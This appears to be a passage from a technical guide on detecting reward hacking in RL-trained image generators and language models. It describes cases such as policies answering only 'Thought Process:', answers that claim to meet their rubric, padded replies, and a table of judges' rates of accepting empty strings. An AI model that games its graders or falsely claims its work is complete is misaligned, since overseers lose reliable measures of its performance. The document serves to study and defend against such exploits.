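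Some exploits may be harder to see. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny edits to an image, often imperceptible to a person, completely change a classifier's answer. They studied training methods that calculate which change to the pixels would raise the score fastest and adjust the generator accordingly. Such methods can lead the generator to images for which a tiny change earns a large reward.

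To measure this risk, they calculate how far the score *r* of a picture **x** can fall when they alter the picture by no more than a small amount ρ:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\mathbf{x}) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(\mathbf{x} + \epsilon) \,\right]$$

A high *S* means that the pictures' scores depend on fine pixel details. During one training run on HPS, *S* was strongly negatively correlated with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67), which were used as proxies for human preference. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size implies, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions during a run will be strongly correlated, and because PickScore and ImageReward can fail to reflect what people see, as Wang and colleagues found.

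In Kim and Sim's example, the HPS score rises while the pictures get visibly worse, so a reviewer would have noticed. But a generator might also raise its score through fine texture that barely changes how the picture looks. A reviewer would then see a good picture with a surprisingly high score, which *S* could help explain.

### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Most of these observations come from papers that introduce a new training method and mention defects to show why it is needed. Hong and colleagues studied the defects themselves. They trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek's image generator, Janus-Pro, with four sets of rewards: HPS alone, Grounding DINO alone, ORM alone, and HPS with Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, but they plot only the first 1,200 for HPS alone because those measurements began to collapse soon afterwards.

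During training they tracked eight scorers, including those used as rewards. Each run mainly improved the measures most like its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the measures of whether the right objects were in the right places. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM had the reverse effect. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier and more moderate gains.

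The generated images show what is lost in the trade-offs that appear in these curves. Under HPS, the backgrounds and colours became so vivid that they looked unreal, and the objects were less faithful. Adding Grounding DINO did not remove the saturation. Under Grounding DINO or ORM alone, the scenes became simpler, with the requested objects in the middle and little around them. This makes sense because an interesting background does not raise a detector's score, and the detector may find an object more easily without one.

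Hong and colleagues also saw physically impossible, duplicated or fused objects under all four sets of rewards, including distorted tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body with the head of a bear. The researchers call these structural defects artifacts and describe them as a universal form of reward hacking.

A defect that was just as common before training is a weakness of the generator that the reward failed to correct. Hong and colleagues do not report how often the defects occurred before and after training, and their benchmark results are mixed. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored the smaller Janus-Pro's realism at 0.36 before training and between 0.41 and 0.48 after it, depending on the reward. For the larger version, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 under HPS and to 0.52 under Grounding DINO, but rose under ORM and under the combined reward. Training may have created some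 of the larger model's defects, but the smaller model probably had many of its defects already.

They do establish that the scorers give little protection against such defects. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, and human judges found only one of them free of defects. They then checked which picture each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer. MANIQA and DeQA in the table are general measures of image quality, and ArtifactReward is the scorer that the team built in response.

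| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

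Random guessing on 202 pairs would score between about 43% and 57% accuracy 95% of the time. HPS scored 53%, so there is no sign that it detects the defects. The aesthetic score's accuracy was 42%, just below this range, which suggests that it tends to favour the defective picture.

HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracies but make different kinds of errors. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. It mostly ignores the defects, so using it as a reward doesn't train the generator to avoid them. HPS always gave the two pictures different scores, but it scored the defective one higher almost half the time. In those cases, training on HPS would encourage the defective version.

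In one pair of images for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the clean image 0.227 and the defective one 0.290. ORM scored them 0.60 and 1.0. Grounding DINO scored both 0.9, presumably because each contained a recognisable handbag and toaster in the right arrangement.

### Turning visible defects into a scorer

Having seen what the scorers missed, Hong and colleagues built one to look for it. They collected about 200 generated pictures, some clean and some defective, and used an existing VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the judge. They left the VLM itself unchanged and searched for a better question to ask it:

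1. The first version was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" The VLM answered it for each of the labelled pictures.
2. The procedure collected the pictures on which the VLM gave the wrong answer, and a language model suggested what was wrong with the question.
3. The language model wrote new versions of the question in light of those suggestions.
4. The procedure tested every version on the labelled pictures, kept the best ones and repeated the process from there.

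A final version tells the VLM to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and badly blended edges, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability that the VLM answers no, relative to the probability that it answers either yes or no:

$$R_{\text{Artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

This came to 0.79 for the clean picture of the handbag and toaster and 0.44 for the defective one. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate over all the pairs. The paper does not say whether the pictures used to refine the question were separate from the 202 pairs. If they overlapped, the accuracy on new pictures could be lower.

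Hong and colleagues repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. For the smaller Janus-Pro trained on HPS, this raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic grade from 0.61 to 0.55. They expected the lower aesthetic grade because the new reward discourages exaggerated colours. On a separate faithfulness benchmark, the HPS version improved from 0.76 to 0.93. The published pictures also look cleaner, but models assigned all of these grades, and the paper reports no blind comparison by people.

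A scorer built this way covers only the kinds of defect someone had already noticed, and it still rated the defective picture higher in 39 pairs. People therefore need to keep looking at the pictures after adding the scorer to the reward.

Mao and colleagues used high-quality reference images instead of labelled defects, because they had noticed that scorers often give such images low marks. During training on PickScore, they compared the mean score of the generated images with that of a reference set they had made with a stronger generator. When the generated images scored higher, they treated this as a possible sign of reward hacking and retrained the scorer to tell the two sets apart.

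Any team with a few hundred good pictures can easily run this check. It can give a false alarm, because a generator may truly surpass its references, but it shows when to look at the samples. In the paper's experiments, its method reached nearly the same PickScore as ordinary Flow-GRPO (22.78 against 22.82), yet human evaluators preferred its pictures for technical quality in 70% of comparisons.

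### When the style changes

A person with three arms is plainly a mistake, but it is much harder to tell whether a change in style is a problem when every picture is competent.

Black and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their generator to show animals in unusual activities. Their prompts combined 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes, and LLaVA's description again supplied the reward. The pictures came to match their prompts much better. The generator improved even on prompts it had never managed before training, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", by carrying over what it had learned from others. But nearly all of the pictures also became more like cartoons or artwork, though nobody had asked for that style.

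The researchers offer two explanations for the shift towards cartoons. Pictures of animals doing human activities are usually cartoons, so the generator may have moved towards the style most common for such scenes in its training data. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise the content of a simple cartoon more easily than that of a photograph, so that the style itself earned reward. They did not test which was right. Scoring cartoons and photographs of the same scenes would be a start, since the second explanation requires the cartoons to score higher.

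Even a clear answer would not settle whether the drift was an exploit. A cartoon of a dolphin on a bike does show a dolphin on a bike, so LLaVA was not wrong about the content. The prompts didn't specify a style, so a reviewer who wanted illustrations for a children's book could reasonably call the training a success, while one who wanted photographs could call it a failure.

The difficulty is clearer in the same team's experiment with an aesthetic score. The scorer was trained on 176,000 human ratings, in which the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. Training on its scores turned a generator of naturalistic pictures into one that made artistic drawings. Black and colleagues present this as evidence that their method works. But the scorer may have favored artwork simply because of which images people had rated, and a reviewer who expected more beautiful photographs could reasonably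 call the result an exploit.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the style on purpose by rewarding Stable Diffusion 3 for images that resembled a set of anime pictures and, separately, a set with a science-fiction theme. A drift towards anime was the goal here but would have been a side effect in Black and colleagues' experiment, and someone looking only at the pictures couldn't tell which it was.

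A team can avoid some of this disagreement by deciding before training which aspects of style should stay fixed. It can also test the generator with prompts that name a style, because ignoring an explicit request is a failure by any standard. On such prompts in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FLUX.1-dev's score fell from 84% to 75% after training on HPS. The drop measures a loss of control that complaints about oversaturated pictures describe only vaguely. Where no prompt or written rule settles a question of style, the team should have several people judge the pictures and measure how often they agree.

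Gradual drift is also easy to miss in a single picture, since any one cartoon may look like a sensible response to its prompt. Black and colleagues make the drift obvious by arranging pictures from successive stages of training in rows. Every picture in a row is made from the same prompt and the same random seed, which fixes the initial noise. Readers can look along a row to see what training changed, and down the last column to see whether unrelated prompts have ended up in the same style.

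## Finding exploits in text scored by a language-model judge

People can't compare long answers at a glance the way Black and colleagues compared rows of pictures. Teams therefore tend to start reading only when a number looks wrong, which is how the best-documented exploit of a language-model judge was found.

### A training run that collapsed to two words

In the run mentioned earlier, whose answers collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens, Zhao and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 30,000 questions. The judge was a much larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B. As the answers shrank, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the initial policy, surged. For a given prompt it is

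$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the current policy gives the answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the same probability for the initial policy. Suppose the initial policy gave some answer once in 10,000 attempts and the current policy gives it 94% of the time. That answer alone contributes 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.0001), or about 8.6, whereas a policy that had not changed at all would have a divergence of 0.

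Neither graph was enough to explain the collapse. A policy that had stopped showing its working would also produce short outputs and move away from the initial policy, and its answers might all be right.

The exploit was obvious from the outputs. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers were only the words "Thought Process:". Another 3% read "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen phrases of this kind made up more than 99% of the answers, and the judge marked about 90% of them correct.

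### Which judges accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues then tested twelve judges with ten fixed strings. These were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the answer to about 18,000 questions, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. The general-purpose judges had instructions to answer NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

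The table shows how often ten of the judges accepted these strings. Researchers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM specifically to check answers.

| Judge | Mean false positive rate | Highest rate | Where the highest rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, competition mathematics |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", school arithmetic |
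| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", school arithmetic |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", general questions |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", high-school mathematics |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, high-school mathematics |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", competition mathematics |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", school arithmetic |
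| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, general questions |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | Colon, general questions |

For training, a judge's highest acceptance rate matters more than its mean, because a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier looks fairly safe on average, but on competition mathematics it accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time. It accepted "Solution" only 0.1% of the time, so a team that tested only that string would have badly underestimated the risk. A policy can only exploit strings it sometimes writes, so it may not find the one the judge accepts most often.

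Most of these judges date from 2024 and 2025, but Lyu and colleagues found a similarly wide spread among judges in 2026.

The larger judge was easier to exploit, with Qwen2.5-72B accepting empty answers about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, so the policy's answer hardly matters. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this. Removing the question from the judge's prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's mean rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, which supports this explanation. On one set of general questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem, and it raised the smaller Qwen model's mean rate from 12.6% to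 40.4%.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human grades, the usual way to validate it, would not have revealed the problem. Five of the researchers graded 500 ordinary answers by hand, and Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts matched theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Yet the same judge accepted "Thought process:" on at least two thirds of the questions in every set. Similarly, Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal its weakness on wrong-drawer episodes.

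To fix the weakness, the team took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had another model answer them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it, and labelled it NO. They then trained Master-RM on the enlarged set, after checking that it contained none of the ten test strings. The 7-billion-parameter version's mean rate was 0.1%, and its agreement with the human graders remained high, at 0.90.

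The extra sentences account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B model on the same 160,000 answers without the additions, and its mean rate had already fallen from 12.6% to 1.1%. The additions mostly removed the remaining weak spots. These tests also used fixed strings, whereas a policy trained against Master-RM can keep trying new ones.

### Replies that no person would give

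The collapsed run was easy to diagnose because the outputs were absurd. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) describe readable exploits in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small model to predict the next turn in everyday conversations between two people. The judge compared each predicted reply with the dataset reply and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the dataset reply.

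The judge's score climbed throughout training. It reached about 1.4 out of 2 for a policy that replied directly and about 1.8 for one that wrote out its reasoning first. In the outputs, the researchers found several habits that explained the gains:

- very long replies
- repeated affirmations of things the other speaker had said
- needless clarifying questions
- several alternative replies in one turn, with the extra ones in parentheses
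- word-for-word copies of recent turns

Most of these would raise the score for simple reasons. A long reply is more likely to include whatever the real one mentioned, and a reply with several alternatives is more likely to contain one that matches. A copied turn is at least on the right topic.

Other measurements confirmed that the policies had become worse at the task. The mean log-probability that the model assigned to the real replies fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 after training without reasoning and −10.2 after training with it. Two people compared the model's replies with real ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred the initial policy's reply 36.5% of the time and never preferred a reply from either judge-trained policy.

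The team tried to remove the exploits one by one. They filtered out some of the simpler ones and added a reward based on length, but new exploits appeared. Part of the problem was that the judge used only two criteria, both about content, and neither penalised a reply for sounding unlike a person. The researchers had considered scoring style and intention as well, but dropped them because even Claude Opus 4.5 agreed only weakly with people on those qualities (correlations of about 0.35).

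All of the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the team had not used for training because of its cost. This is a good reason to have a stronger model regrade samples. Opus might still have been exploited if it had been the training judge, though, because the policy was trained against a different model and not optimized against Opus's own weaknesses.

### Answers that grade themselves

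Training with rubrics has produced a more blatant exploit, in which the policy praises its own answer. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the policy earned a reward of 1 only if the answer met all of them. Early on, the researchers saw answers containing remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into granting the reward.

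They responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required the last sentence to be complete. Because the reward was all or nothing, the policy received no reward for a response that failed either criterion.

He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the extra criteria, the policy wrote five jokes, but without them it followed each joke with a note explaining which requirements the joke met. It then wrote that the whole set complied, revised one joke and printed the set again, and was still repeating itself when the output ended. The researchers say the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and give no exploit rates.

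Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and elsewhere (2025) made the same kind of repair more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They collected answers with unusually high rewards from their first training runs, sorted the recurring tricks into categories and wrote a separate rubric against them. In later runs, failing this rubric could cancel the reward from every other criterion. They report that training became more stable and could run for longer.

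*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, from models trained to answer science questions. In one of its methods, the policy first imitated answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One question asked for a derivation of the probabilities of a physical system's states. The policy's answer included statements that it presented the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and it ended with the statement that it "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. A policy trained by another method wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

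After seeing answers like this, the team searched for similar phrases. The search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75.2%) generated after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The team had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with new instructions to ignore claims of correctness and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. The mean score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the judge could evidently detect the exploit once someone had described it.

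For the other training method, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.894 to 0.889. The small drop adds little evidence, because the team regraded only the flagged answers and the mean could not have fallen much whatever the rest contained. This policy rarely used the phrases in the search, but it might still have exploited the judge in other ways.

A different trick appeared when Wang and colleagues asked the larger model only for a complete answer, instead of telling it to maximise its rubric score. The policy that learned from these answers began to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote notes such as "Discuss the performance implications" and "Provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. Late in training, 42.6% of answers met the rule of having five or more bullet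 points that began with verbs like "discuss" and "provide". Regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

In the run with the self-praising answers, the judge gave full marks to all eight answers for 41.2% of prompts. A small model should not produce so many perfect sets on hard science questions, so a rate this high is a good reason to start reading the answers.

### Why text is harder to inspect than pictures

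Some of the difficulty is simply time, since a missing step in a derivation may be in the last paragraph of a long answer.

Readers can miss a plain failure even in a short text. He and colleagues also show an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party as an example of what their method achieves with a well-trained judge. It is cheerful and tidy, with none of the self-evaluation seen earlier. But the user had asked for only five exclamation marks and the invitation has ten, which few people would notice without counting.

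A reader who does not know the subject will miss many errors. The five people who graded answers for Zhao and colleagues all had doctoral-level backgrounds in computer science or statistics, but they still needed search engines to verify facts and constants in other fields. They settled each verdict by majority vote. To check an answer about a chart, the reader also needs the chart, because the answer can describe details that are not in it.

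Exploits are hardest to spot when they look like conscientious work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that required some statement to be present, so the model could raise its score by adding statements but gained little by leaving out bad ones. Some criteria required advice to consult a doctor, and a stock disclaimer could satisfy them.

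The judge was right that the added statements were there, so the fault in this case lay in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors by the judge from limitations of the rubric. When the rubric is at fault, a reviewer who checks answers against it may approve the same padded answers as the judge. *CARE* (2026) proposes rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding a new one when no existing criterion covers the behaviour. The fix by He and colleagues was to add a criterion. A criterion that requires a disclaimer would need rewriting, perhaps to require that the advice fit the patient's symptoms.

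Real runs may combine several of these problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes exploits in practice as subtle and involving more than one of the judge's biases. The researchers deliberately gave judges known biases to study the effects in isolation, but a reviewer of an ordinary run has no list of the judge's biases.

### A reading checklist

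These cases suggest an order of work for someone with a batch of highly scored answers.

1. Sort the answers by length and count exact duplicates. This takes seconds and would have exposed the run that wrote "Thought Process:".
2. Read the prompt and the answer before looking at the rubric or the score, and decide whether the answer would satisfy the person who asked. Padding is easier to recognise before a list of criteria makes each addition look useful.
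3. Cross out every sentence that describes or praises the answer, and every instruction to supply something that the answer never supplies. Then judge what is left. Instructions are legitimate if the user asked for advice, and so is an outline if the content follows it.
4. For each criterion that earned credit, find the words that earned it. A heading or a restatement of the criterion does not count. If a stronger judge has regraded the answer, begin with the criteria on which the two judges disagree. *Rubric Dropout* tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects.
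5. Put the initial policy's answer to the same prompt alongside. Look for new habits such as copied sentences, several alternatives where one was wanted, or a disclaimer that now appears everywhere.
6. Check at least one factual claim, calculation or explicit instruction in full. Count the words or exclamation marks if the user set a number, and pass technical answers to someone who knows the field.
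7. After changing the rubric, filter or judge, read a fresh batch from the new run. Searching it for the old phrases is not enough, because Gandhi and colleagues found new exploits after their filters had removed the old ones.

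## Choosing which outputs to look at, and how many

A reviewer can look at only a small part of what a policy produces. One of the training runs by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 answers, so a reviewer who reads 100 of them sees about one in 770. Whether 100 is enough depends on how common the exploit is and how the reviewer picked the answers.

### The chance of seeing an exploit

Suppose that a share *p* of a checkpoint's outputs show an exploit, and that a reviewer draws *n* outputs at random. Each output is free of the exploit with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

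$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance, the reviewer needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) outputs, rounded up.

| Exploit rate | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.011% (19 in 174,760) | about 27,600 |

The last row is a real case. Before any training, Lyu and colleagues had a small language model answer 21,845 mathematics problems eight times each. They used a program to search the 174,760 responses for 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone opening brace or a bare claim to be correct, and found 19 such answers. No team will read 27,600 answers to find one. The program could find them only because earlier papers had described what to look for.

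The formula assumes that the draws are independent, but several answers to one prompt often share a fault. If either all or none of the answers to each prompt have it, 160 answers to 20 prompts are no more likely to reveal the fault than 20 answers, one per prompt. Drawing one output per prompt avoids the problem. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every case. At a 5% exploit rate, a reviewer who misses half the cases needs 119 outputs instead of 59.

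### What a clean sample shows

The same formula gives a ceiling on the exploit rate when a sample contains no exploits. The ceiling is the rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance of occurring, so it solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, the answer is close to

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a reviewer who sees 100 clean outputs and no exploits can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below about 3%. For example, the humanoid trained by Rocamonde and colleagues succeeded in all 100 rollouts on each of five tasks. If the one person who labelled the rollouts was right, those five policies probably fail less than 3% of the time. A sample describes only the checkpoint and prompts it came from, so the other checkpoints could be worse.

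People in other fields use the rule for the same purpose. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never occurred in a drug trial, since their absence from the trial does not show that the drug never causes them. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a way to estimate how many records match a description. It uses 90% confidence, which lowers the 3 to 2.3.

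The rarer the behaviour, the less a reviewer learns from a clean sample. Kaur (2026) shows this for safety tests of language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 520 outputs are all clean, that result is about 14 times as likely under a true rate of 0.5% as under 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely under a rate of 0.05% as under 0.1%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing about which of those two rates is correct.

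Finding one case does not prove that the rate is high. A reviewer who reads 299 outputs to catch an exploit that occurs 1% of the time still has a 78% chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 0.5%.

The rule needs adjusting when a sample contains some exploits but not others. Suppose a reviewer looks for 14 patterns, sees three, and wants one ceiling that holds for all of the other 11. Checking more patterns increases the chance that at least one common pattern is missing from the sample by luck. Splitting the 5% risk of error among the 14 raises the ceiling to ln(14/0.05)/*n*, or about 5.6/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops methods for this problem, which engineers also face when they monitor many components that have never failed.

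### Predicting which exploit comes first

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per training step (256 in their runs), and *p̂* is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern. FPR is the judge's false positive rate, the share of test problems on which it accepts the pattern as correct. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses per step that follow the pattern at the start of training.

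At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, the 14 patterns would have a combined exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one, which is too little to matter in a run of 300 steps. When the team trained the unmodified policy against an easily fooled judge, only 5 of its 76,800 responses followed any of the patterns, and no exploit took hold.

They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with worthless strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares among the strings across three versions of the policy, so a string that a judge readily accepted was common in one version and rare in another. They then trained these policies against seven judges. There were 36 main runs, including three control runs without planted strings.

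An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing by the judge's error rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 of the 12, and choosing by the policy's own habits alone would have identified it in 2. In five runs, the pattern took hold first because it was fairly high on both measures, though it was highest on neither.

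This is weaker evidence than 12 independent successes would be, because the runs started from only three policies. The planted strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than in ordinary data. The team's follow-up runs partly address both concerns. They built six new starting policies with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the judge's error rate or the policy's habits predicted the other. The predictions based on exposure were correct all six times.

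In one of these runs, the starting policy answered with a single brace 2.58% of the time, and the judge accepted that answer on 69% of problems. The policy answered "Thought process:", the string that had taken over the run by Zhao and colleagues, 0.56% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 86% of problems. The exposures were about 4.6 for the brace and 1.2 for "Thought process:". Testing only the judge would have made "Thought process:" look like the greater risk, but the policy adopted the brace first, at step 40.

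Exposure also helps explain an odd result in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Researchers fine-tuned a small judge to make it more accurate, and a policy trained against it learned to exploit it. No exploit appeared in training with the original judge, even though it was less accurate and accepted many worthless strings. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace almost five times as often as the original. In their own runs on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three attempts and the original in one.

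A team can calculate exposures before training. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy for each set of problems. By the rule of three, a pattern that never appears in 4,000 responses makes up less than 0.075% of the policy's responses, which limits its exposure to 0.19. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

That threshold should not be applied to other projects, because it comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained for 300 steps, and a rare pattern has more chances to be rewarded in a longer run. The method also covers only patterns that someone has thought to list. One way to extend the list is to read a few hundred of the initial policy's stranger answers.

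### When to look, and on which prompts

Exploits appear in rewarded responses well before they become common. In the main runs, a pattern counted as exploited once its share had risen by five percentage points, and by then it had appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. Patterns with higher exposure reached this threshold sooner. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the first exploit in each run predicts onset near step 138 for an exposure of 2 and near step 54 for an exposure of 5. The 90% range is wide, from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it.

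Other experiments give even less reason to rely on a single date. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often before training began had a later onset than policies that had hacked less. Onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and it differed between runs with identical settings.

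*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports six runs with biases planted in the judge, in which exploits began at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A single inspection at step 100 would have missed four of them because they had not yet begun. Reading a small sample at regular intervals is safer than reading a large one at a single point. A reviewer who reads 20 outputs every 50 steps has at least a 95% chance, at each inspection, of seeing any exploit that has reached 14% of outputs.

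It is worth oversampling hard prompts when choosing outputs to read. Lyu and colleagues trained on either hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, or easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Among the runs with planted strings, an exploit took hold in 12 of 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems.

The reason lies in how GRPO turns scores into advantages. When a share *q* of the eight answers to a problem receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

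$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A worthless string has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight answers the judge accepts, and 0.54 if the judge also accepts five correct answers. The judges accepted worthless strings equally often on both sets, but an accepted string on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the influence on training. The hard and easy sets also had different mixes of sources, which could account for some of the gap.

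Ambiguous prompts are worth extra attention too. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, under a reward that favoured refusal. The smallest model hacked the reward in 42.6% of outputs on clear cases and 48.1% on borderline ones.

Inspection has to continue after the first exploit appears, because a second can replace it. In the run with the lone brace, the judge at first accepted roughly 22% of all answers, so both planted strings scored well above their groups' averages. As braces filled the groups, the average rose towards 69%, the brace's acceptance rate, and the brace lost most of its advantage. "Thought process:" kept an advantage because the judge accepted it 86% of the time. It met the threshold at step 170 and had replaced the brace by step 300. Exposure could not have predicted this change,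 because it describes only the start of training.

Outputs should also be inspected again after a fix. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright, and an exploit still took hold in all four. In two of them, the rule blocked the string that the judge accepted most often, but a different string had taken hold in the original run, and it did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold, but another replaced it, and the exploit began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

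The new inspection should use a fresh sample of prompts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) examined 205 failures of a trained image generator and found two recurring exploits, garbled lettering that nobody had requested and photographic realism where the prompt asked for another style. The researchers added checks for both and trained a second version. Out of 1,000 test prompts, a VLM judged the first version clearly worse than the untrained generator on 204 and the second version clearly worse on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Rechecking only the prompts where the first version failed would have missed 142 of the second version's failures.

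### High scores and disagreements

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the exploit rate, but most of the outputs in it will have nothing wrong with them. Reading highly scored outputs finds exploits faster. At the start of the run with the lone brace, a reviewer would have needed to read 115 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit, but only about 36 if they were drawn from answers the judge had accepted.

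The drawback is that a high-scoring sample cannot give the exploit rate, because a successful exploit is by definition more common there than elsewhere. The reviewer can correct for this by also reading some of the other outputs and weighting each group by its true size:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

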